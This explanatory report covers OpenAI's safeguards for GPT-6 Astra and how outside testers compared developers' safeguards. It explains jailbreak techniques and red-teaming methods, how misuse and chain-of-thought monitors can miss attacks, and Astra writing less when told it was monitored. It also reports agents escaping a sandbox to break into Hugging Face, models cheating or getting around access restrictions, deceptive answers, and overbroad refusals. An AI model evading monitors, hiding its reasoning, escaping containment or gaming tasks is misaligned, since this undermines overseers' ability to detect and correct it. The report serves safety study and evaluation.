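OpenAI reports several tests of Astra's own refusals, and one outside test of Astra with its safeguards on:

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely by the model | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely by the model | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless biology requests the model didn't refuse | 98.9% | 97.8% |
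| Jailbreaks for high-risk biology that the model resisted | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Jailbreaks for severe biology that the model resisted | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| SecureBio: requests it wanted refused that the system refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests that the system allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Earlier models depended heavily on the monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol by itself failed against more than nine in ten of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, so the layers around it had to stop nearly all of them. Comparing Sol with Astra may exaggerate Astra's progress if OpenAI collected many of these jailbreaks because they worked on earlier models. Even so, refusal training seems to stop far more of them on Astra than it did on Sol. In a stricter setting that OpenAI can switch on for high-risk situations, Astra gave safe responses to 97.7% of the biology prompts.

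SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a smaller improvement and a clearer drawback. The share of requests that got an answer when SecureBio thought they shouldn't fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%, but wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio's test also counted "soft" refusals, where the model replies without really answering the question.

Astra's 17.1% failure rate is surprisingly high compared with OpenAI's own results. This may be because SecureBio wants models to refuse some requests that OpenAI's policy allows. If so, better detection wouldn't close the gap. SecureBio also noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers that got through varied widely in risk.

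To test its safeguards against cyber attacks, OpenAI tried known jailbreaks, systematic variations on them and automated searches for new ones. It measured success partly with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits. Neither the known jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

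Part of this automated red teaming used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. That counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking models. It is a sign of serious effort, but it can't be converted into the time a human attacker would need. The automated attackers could also read Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't.

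Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get content that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much it damaged the model's abilities. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, an advantage over ordinary users. But OpenAI, which had even more access, had found new jailbreaks in its own searches, so the four organisations' failure to find any doesn't show that none existed. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent.

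### Why OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately

OpenAI trains Astra to handle biological misuse separately from its classifiers and offline checks. This is meant to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the others.

ChatGPT agent's figures illustrate how much difference this can make. The model gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of a set of difficult prompts from OpenAI's expert red teamers, and the reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of its own hard cases. If both rates applied to the same attacks and the failures were unrelated, about 2% of attacks would get past both layers. If the monitor instead missed every attack that the model failed to refuse, 12.1% would get through, about six times as many.

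OpenAI doesn't explain why training the layers together would make their mistakes more alike. One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for answers the monitor accepts would learn to avoid the harmful answers the monitor can recognise, so the harmful answers it still gave would mostly be ones the monitor misses. Training both layers on the same examples could also leave them with the same gaps.

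Separate training can't remove every weakness that the model and its monitor share. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used the same threat taxonomy to train the model and to build the monitor, so anything the taxonomy wrongly classes as safe will probably get past both. Activation classifiers may have a related problem, because if Astra fails to detect that a disguised request is dangerous, its activations may contain less evidence of the danger.

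The best way to measure how many attacks get past both the model's refusals and the monitor is to run the monitor only on attacks that have already got past the refusals. The 2025 test of 309 unsafe conversations came close to this, and the monitor missed only four. That suggests the two layers had quite different weaknesses, at least against people who weren't adapting to the monitor.

### Does the misuse monitor read the chain of thought?

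OpenAI's documents don't make clear whether the misuse monitor reads the guarded model's chain of thought. For Astra, OpenAI says the monitor covers "prompts and generations", scans messages in the conversation and classifies "a particular generated response". This description doesn't mention the chain of thought, although OpenAI does say that the separate misalignment monitor reads it. The most natural reading is that the misuse monitor sees only the conversation and the answer, though "generations" could include private reasoning.

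The documents on earlier models are no clearer about whether the monitor reads the model's reasoning. ChatGPT agent's system card lists user messages, tool calls and the final output as what its monitor scans. But in its account of FAR.AI's testing, the card says the safeguards rely on monitoring "during the reasoning and tool-use process". It says this is more robust than monitoring the final output alone, because the monitor can take the model's intent into account. Either some part of the safeguards did read ChatGPT agent's reasoning, or the passage uses "reasoning" loosely to cover the steps an agent takes before its answer.

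OpenAI let AISI read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which is the monitors' own reasoning about a case. This access helped AISI understand why an attack had failed, but it doesn't show what the monitors could read of the guarded model.

### What happens to the account

Blocking one answer doesn't stop a person from asking again, so OpenAI also looks at the account's behaviour over time. It checks for repeated attempts to chain exploits, large-scale vulnerability research and repeated requests for practical biological help that its policy forbids. It may act on dual-use work that looks legitimate if there are signs of malicious intent or the requests keep moving towards something harmful.

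OpenAI can take steps that are more severe than extra monitoring but less severe than a ban. It can block more strictly, cut off access to the strongest biology or cyber capabilities, or ask the user to apply for vetted access. The monitor also uses more context for accounts rated as higher risk. This should help against users who spread a harmful task over several conversations that each look acceptable.

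Enforcement is harder when people reach the model through another company's app, because all the requests come from one customer. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that lets developers label their individual users. OpenAI can then withhold answers from a suspicious user until the monitor has checked them, or ban that person without cutting off the whole app. Developers don't have to use the identifier, but OpenAI says it may revoke access for those who refuse if it keeps seeing harmful biology requests from their apps. Some customers have agreements that stop OpenAI from keeping the model's output, but it still screens their traffic for biological and chemical risks and can act on what it finds.

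OpenAI tested enforcement for ChatGPT agent by sending two days of red-team traffic through the normal process. The system queued every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned all their accounts. This is a good result against people who attack constantly, but weaker evidence about a patient attacker who spreads requests across several accounts, a tactic OpenAI lists among the ways someone might try to get around its safeguards.

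## What does reading a model's chain of thought add, and when does it fail?

OpenAI's misuse monitor appears to judge only the conversation and the answer. A chain-of-thought monitor also reads the guarded model's reasoning, which can show how the model understood a request and what it plans to do. OpenAI runs a chain-of-thought monitor on GPT-6 Astra, but built it to catch misalignment. Astra's reasoning also gives monitors less evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

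### What the reasoning can reveal

Suppose a user disguises a question about a poison as one about food safety. The prompt looks harmless, and the answer may too if it keeps to the user's vocabulary. But the model has to work out what the user wants before it can help, and it may write that down in its chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can then use the model's interpretation instead of having to detect the disguise by itself.

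Reading a model's chain of thought can expose a disguised request only if the model detected the disguise. If it didn't, its reasoning will look as harmless as the prompt. This kind of monitoring should therefore help most with attacks that persuade a model to do something it recognises as dangerous, and least with attacks that hide the danger from it.

An agent's reasoning can also explain actions that are ambiguous by themselves. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. A record of the transfer alone wouldn't show whether the instructions came from the user or the website.

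According to OpenAI, AISI found something similar when it tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks. Astra often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies. In some cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the replies as automated, which makes a misunderstanding less likely.

Investigators can also use a model's chain of thought after an incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that he thinks the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought.

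### Looking for deception in GPT-5's reasoning

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported running a chain-of-thought monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor looked for deception, which OpenAI defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For example, an answer that says the model ran a test may look fine even though the model's reasoning shows that it never ran one.

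The monitor flagged about 4.8% of answers from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning model. On a separate internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive conversations and that 81% of its flags were correct.

A lower rate of flags could mean that GPT-5 deceived users less or that its reasoning revealed less. Results that OpenAI added to the system card in April 2026 support the first explanation. They show that GPT-5's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's, and that GPT-5 was about as bad as o3 at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to admit when it couldn't complete a task.

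The rates are less certain. Like the misuse monitor's precision, the 81% applies to real use only if deception is about as common there as it was in the internal dataset. The flags also covered some minor problems. GPT-5 more often failed to cite sources when its instructions required them, but in many of those cases it had no relevant ones.

OpenAI used this monitor to measure behaviour and doesn't describe it as blocking anything. Deception is also different from misuse, since a model that openly gives a user a dangerous recipe hasn't deceived anyone.

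### How Astra's misalignment monitor works

With Astra, OpenAI began running a chain-of-thought monitor on customers' live conversations. The monitor covers ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the Responses API, which developers use to build their own agents. It checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user asked for, such as moving sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes.

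OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that when the monitor pauses a conversation, users can sometimes read the findings, compare them with what they wanted and let the agent continue with the monitor still on. Users can't resume a conversation that the monitor has ended, which happens in some cases on mobile and for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain. They also can't resume an API conversation that the monitor has stopped.

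The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so it can react too late. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The guide advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

Coverage depends on how a developer connects to Astra:

| Type of connection | Does the monitor read it? | Can the monitor stop it automatically? |
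|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that links successive requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Without the link, the monitor can't combine separate requests into one conversation. This is a serious gap for long tasks, where the problem may only show up across many steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states less precisely that the monitoring covers "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment, whereas the developer guide and the system card both exclude Chat Completions.

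OpenAI says the monitoring has a "significant compute cost". The 20% figure in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* may include monitoring inside the company as well as Astra's external monitor.

OpenAI doesn't report how often the external monitor catches real problems or raises false alarms. The best evidence comes from the version it uses internally. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers of monitoring. Activation probes first check for suspicious patterns, and then reviewer models read the reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

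OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what the agents had done, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

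A live case in September 2026 is better evidence. Business Today reports that a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how much reading the reasoning helped, because the system also had access to the agents' actions.

### How much carries over to misuse?

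Astra's misalignment monitor checks whether the agent is doing what the user wanted. If Astra faithfully follows a malicious user's harmful instructions, the monitor has little to flag. Letting users resume a paused conversation also makes sense only if they can be trusted, because in a misuse case the attacker would decide whether to continue. OpenAI therefore relies on its separate two-tier monitor for biological, chemical and cyber misuse.

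The two kinds of harm overlap when someone hijacks another person's agent. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page telling the agent to send them the user's private files, and the agent obeys, the attacker is misusing the agent against its user. The misalignment monitor is supposed to catch such actions because the user never asked for them.

Researchers have tried several designs for misuse monitors that also read the reasoning. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), a language model uses a harmful question, the guarded model's chain of thought and 100 labelled examples to predict whether the guarded model will refuse or give harmful help. A guardrail built this way could act before the user sees any of the answer, whereas an output classifier must wait until the answer has begun.

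*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) sets a similar task and tells the monitor not to judge whether the reasoning itself is harmful. A model may think through dangerous details before refusing or giving a safe, general answer. A monitor that reacted to those details would block answers that would have been safe.

*ReasoningShield* (2025) trains filters to find harmful content in a model's reasoning. This is useful if users can read the reasoning, since a dangerous detail there would reach them even if the final answer left it out. *ReasoningShield* also finds that filters trained on questions and answers perform poorly on chains of thought, so a developer can't rely on an existing output classifier to check them. *HarmThoughts* (2026) provides a benchmark for detecting specific kinds of harmful behaviour in reasoning.

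These research projects don't establish how well the approach would work on live traffic. The most useful test would run one monitor on the same misuse attempts with and without access to the guarded model's reasoning. OpenAI made that comparison for misalignment in Astra but doesn't report one for misuse.

Before release, OpenAI's red teamers read Astra's chain of thought to find out why a jailbreak worked or failed, then adapt their next attempt.

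### Why Astra's reasoning gives monitors less evidence

All these methods depend on monitorability. To measure it, OpenAI had Astra perform tasks and then had GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. These covered whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken, and whether it had cheated. OpenAI then compared the monitor's answers with the correct labels.

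The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it clears, which gives the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

OpenAI varied what the monitor could read and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

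| What the monitor read, besides the inputs | Astra's average score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

The last row matters most, because Astra's live monitor reads all of this material.

Most of the drop in the first row comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra reasons at length, its score mostly recovers.

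Some of the difference remains even then. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, the gap largely closed with longer reasoning, but Astra still scored lower than Sol when both models' reasoning was equally short. This was mostly because of how the monitor distinguished cheating from honest work. Astra's wording also contributed slightly, because it often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't think this wording necessarily shows deliberate concealment.

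The improvement in action-only monitoring is also smaller than it looks. Astra's final answers acknowledged outside influences more often in some tests, but part of the gain came from the monitor misjudging Sol. In another test, Astra leaked confidential figures and hid them less skilfully than Sol did, which raised its monitorability score even though it behaved no better.

Astra can also do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI tested the models on competition maths problems without a chain of thought, measuring difficulty by how long the problems take people. Astra could solve about half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

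This complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol received 73. OpenAI's monitor relied on the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better. The effect is probably limited, because serious flags cover visible actions such as deleting data without approval. Astra also did much better in tests that scored actions. In one, it tried to get around a warning or access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

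### Can a model control what it writes in its reasoning?

Monitorability also depends on whether a model can control what appears in its chain of thought, which OpenAI calls controllability. A test called CoT-Control gives the model an ordinary problem and an instruction about its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the example of answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A low score is good for monitoring because it suggests the model would also struggle to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

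Earlier models were bad at following instructions about their chain of thought. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did so in 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. Most models in the accompanying study scored below 10%, although they were much better at following similar instructions in their final answers.

OpenAI gives comparable figures for its later models, using chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

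| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Longer reasoning is harder to control, so GPT-5.4's 0.3% doesn't belong in this table. AISI found the same pattern in its own version of the test. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from Astra's generation, scored much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol than to Astra.

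A model's ability to control its chain of thought is a misalignment risk only if the model has some reason to hide what it is doing. In misuse, the user may want the reasoning to look innocent, and CoT-Control measures how well a model follows a user's instructions about its reasoning. A misuse monitor therefore can't treat Astra's chain of thought as free of the user's influence. However, the test uses harmless academic problems, and OpenAI doesn't report how often Astra would follow such instructions while helping with something dangerous.

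OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, but says this evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to do so. In one test, though, Astra wrote much less when it was told only that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. GPT-6 Sol didn't show this effect. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had listed awareness of monitoring as something that might lead models to hide their reasoning.

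Difficult tasks are still hard to conceal. OpenAI gave Astra extra maths problems to solve secretly during coding work, each of which took it at least 1,000 tokens. A monitor that could read everything detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that it can do without a chain of thought. This is reassuring for now, but AISI's results suggest that Astra can do many more tasks this way than Sol can.

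OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that it wouldn't accept further losses in monitoring beyond an unspecified "limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI found the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but thinks monitors that also read actions can still catch some sabotage and escape attempts.

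### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers can try to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring by not grading it during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If a grader reads the reasoning and takes off points for thoughts about cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Training may therefore produce a model that still cheats but no longer leaves evidence for a monitor. If the grader sees only answers and actions, this particular incentive to leave cheating out of the reasoning disappears.

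Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hadn't seen in previous models. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's reasoning faced no significant direct grading. If so, avoiding such grading wasn't enough to prevent the increase. By contrast, the study described by The Decoder had found that one common form of reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold.

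OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It found that Astra's control increased along with its ability to work without written reasoning, but this doesn't show that either caused the other. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that penalising long reasoning could make a model skip important steps. Such a penalty would fit with Astra's short chains of thought, but OpenAI doesn't say that it used one.

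Indirect pressure is also possible. If developers use a monitor's flags to decide which behaviours to train away or which version to release, they will tend to favour models whose reasoning triggers fewer flags. This could happen even if no grader reads the reasoning.

Some critics blame Astra's design. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, which cites The Information, OpenAI tried a technique called "opaque recurrence" in Astra. The model processes a request repeatedly inside its network, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it out as text. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, warned that scaling this up could make monitoring impossible.

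OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company remained committed to readable chains of thought. Infobae reports that he called the original report confused but didn't deny that Astra uses more internal processing. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. That leaves open whether the changes contributed to Astra's ability to work without written reasoning.

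### Adding actions and activations

Reading a model's actions alongside its reasoning helps when the harm involves visible actions. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a system planted as a trap. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions caught every successful attack, even when Astra knew its reasoning was being monitored. A monitor designed for simulated sabotage also caught nearly every successful attempt when it could read everything. But the system OpenAI uses in practice didn't always give the sabotage the top priority that alerts its security team.

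Monitoring a model's actions is less useful when the harm looks like ordinary work. For example, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, its answers may look like honest mistakes. For misuse, monitoring actions should help more against cyber attacks, where an agent has to run code or contact other systems, than with biology questions, where the harmful output may just be text.

Activation probes could cover some of the cases in which a model writes little, because a model that leaves a thought out of its chain of thought still has to perform the computation that leads to its answer. OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring and is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the reasoning. However, a probe gives only a score, while a written chain of thought can show an investigator what the model was trying to do. Google's results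 also suggest that probes might not stop an attacker who adapts.

### What outsiders can check

Most people outside OpenAI can't read Astra's full chain of thought. Its API provides summaries instead, but AISI found that these were sometimes missing, with up to 80% absent in long simulated cyber tasks. AISI had planned to monitor summarised reasoning in its own cyber tests, and warned that gaps this large could undermine that approach if they continued after release. Even a complete set of summaries could leave out details that would reveal a problem.

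Limited access also makes models harder to compare. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought for two days of its three-day evaluation. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use results from the older GPT-5.5 as the baseline for how often Astra wrote about being tested.

Publishing the full chain of thought would make outside checking easier, but it would also help attackers find jailbreaks, just as seeing it helped OpenAI's own red teamers. Sharing it only with vetted testers reduces this risk, but what they find then depends on how much access and time the developer gives them.

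## How do the safeguards of different developers compare under independent testing?

It's hard to rank developers by their own results, because each company chooses its own questions, attacks and grading. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the research group that had tested ChatGPT agent a year earlier, ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed against hundreds.

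### How FAR.AI ran the test

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of these techniques because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely shared attacks. Each test attack combined several techniques. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red teamer designed another 500 around techniques that tend to work.

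The team wrote 360 harmful requests to use with these attacks, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly state a harmful aim. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, ask for technical details with little legitimate use.

Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken over two million prompts, so the team eliminated attacks over three rounds. An attack had to work on 4 of 8 requests in an area, then on 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on 54 of the full 72. The team counted an attack as universal if it passed the final round in at least one area.

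A language model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to comply with the request, stay relevant to it and contain at least half of the harmful content listed in a rubric. The relevance check matters because participants in Anthropic's first contest scored well by replacing the harmful question with a harmless one.

### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
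|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

The totals are 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the attacks share techniques, so these aren't hundreds of separate weaknesses. FAR.AI also tested the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks for them either.

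Expert guidance made the attacks much more effective. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. But both kinds of attack did best on the same models and in the same areas, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively and didn't reveal new ones.

In biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert's attacks also found none for Grok 4.5, although they had found ten for the earlier Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3. xAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards mainly in biology.

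Errors in the grading make the biology result less certain. Timm and colleagues compared the automatic grader with human judgments on 600 answers and found that it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If that rate applied evenly, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 48, below the 54 it needed. The grader found the ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so it can't have missed them all, but it may have missed some.

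The zeros for Claude and GPT probably aren't due to the grader missing jailbreaks. FAR.AI team members checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after reviewing their disagreements with the grader, found no real jailbreaks. The settings didn't favour the two strongest models either. FAR.AI began testing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level but ran Grok and Gemini at their highest, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

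### What the costs mean

The $58 figure is an average, based on what FAR.AI spent on random search and how many universal jailbreaks it found. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower cost of $24 for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5. It also claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every area. That goes further than the full results, in which most random jailbreaks worked in only one area and none was universal in biology.

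Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries one attack at a time, drops weak ones early and confirms promising ones on about a hundred requests. The estimate, which accounts for nearly identical attacks, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Cyber was the cheapest of the four areas for attacks on Grok under the earlier estimate but is the most expensive under this one, so the costs for individual areas depend heavily on the method.

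The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all possible attacks would work. But FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 of them could still work.

The bound is also rough. It stays at $14,200 whether or not the attacker drops weak attacks early, although dropping them cuts the estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 by a factor of five to seven. The order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gap. When Timm and colleagues varied the main assumptions in their estimate, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

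### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published the results with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers should make their models resist known or easily found combinations of these techniques. The standard covers only the five areas tested. Timm and colleagues argue that any leading developer could meet it with publicly described defences that competitors already use, such as input and output filters, activation probes and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

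Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that people can break the model with public techniques. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks. FAR.AI left out attacks that query a model repeatedly and adapt to its responses, which can be particularly effective against the strongest systems. It also tested the models only through a chat interface, without tools.

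FAR.AI also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Anthropic had found that some ways of getting past its filters made Claude much worse at answering science questions. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it.

The ranking also does not count refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would tie for first place. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and a block that broad leaves an attacker few ways to disguise a biology request.

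FAR.AI had helped red team earlier safeguards at the two companies that did best, so those companies may have already fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI knew how to find. Such fixes make safeguards stronger, but they could also make them look better on FAR.AI's test than they would on an unfamiliar one. FAR.AI also gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, so a future edition that reuses these attacks would partly measure whether developers had patched them.

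### Can the differences be credited to filters?

FAR.AI tested complete systems, so its results can't separate the effect of a model's refusal training from the effect of the filters around it. Timm and colleagues think the strongest results come from more than a year of work on layered defences, and point to the classifiers Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and the monitor OpenAI introduced that July.

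OpenAI's own figures support this for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the surrounding safeguards, the model resisted few of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks, so if FAR.AI's attacks were broadly similar, the safeguards must have stopped most of them. But having a filter doesn't guarantee protection. xAI also describes input filters for chemical and biological requests, and Grok 4.5 still had universal jailbreaks for chemistry.

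A tester can find out what each layer of safeguards contributes only if the developer switches some layers off. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI did this for SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had tested GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when its biology classifiers were off. With all the production safeguards on, every version refused these requests.

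The classifiers made up for a failure in the model's own training, so testing only the finished product would have revealed nothing wrong. Layered safeguards are supposed to work this way, but the failure left the system without a backup. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers.

### Why refusal rates on single prompts mislead

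Counting how many harmful requests each model refuses is a simple way to compare models, but FAR.AI's results show that it can miss a lot. When Timm and colleagues sent the chemistry and explosives requests without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of them, even though each had ten chances to comply. On that test, Grok 4.5 would have looked about as safe as Claude Fable 5. The high refusal rates in xAI's own test of Grok 4.5 gave a similar impression.

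Anthropic criticised this kind of testing in a paper published on 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argues that a model can refuse a request at first but give the same information after several follow-up questions. In one example, a user planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and the user's aim is clear only from the whole conversation.

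Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is much stricter than requiring it to refuse one prompt. If a model had an independent 2% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations. A user who learns from each refusal could succeed more often.

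A high refusal rate can also reflect bad behaviour. Business Standard reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well, even though a person in distress needs a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. It also cautions that automatic graders may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful information follows.

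Cisco, a networking and security company, measured the difference between single prompts and longer conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models, meaning models whose weights, the numbers that make them work, aren't public. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives these attack success rates:

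| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | low single digits | nearly 25% |
| Claude models | low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | relatively high | about 8% |

Developers rank differently depending on the test. The Claude models had the best results on single prompts, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate over several turns. Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off had the highest, at 88%. Turning reasoning on roughly halved that rate, so two users of the same model can have very different safeguards.

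Part of the increase may come from having more chances. GPT-5.4's rate rose about ninefold, which implies a starting point near 2.8%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 13% in five independent attempts and about 25% in ten. The whole rise therefore can't be attributed to persuasion, though the longer test is still fair because real attackers can also keep trying.

Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Cisco's researchers also got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude or GPT, but the two results are compatible because FAR.AI's attacks followed a fixed script and had to work on three-quarters of the requests in an area, while Cisco's researchers could adjust their approach and needed only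 individual answers.

### What government testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute has attacked safeguards from most of the leading developers, with more access than FAR.AI needed for its leaderboard. Xander Davies, who leads red teaming there, gave a talk about this work after the release of GPT-5. The summary of the talk in *State of Jailbreaks* reports a 100% success rate in jailbreaking frontier models. It also reports that developers' dedicated engineering had made the attacks significantly harder.

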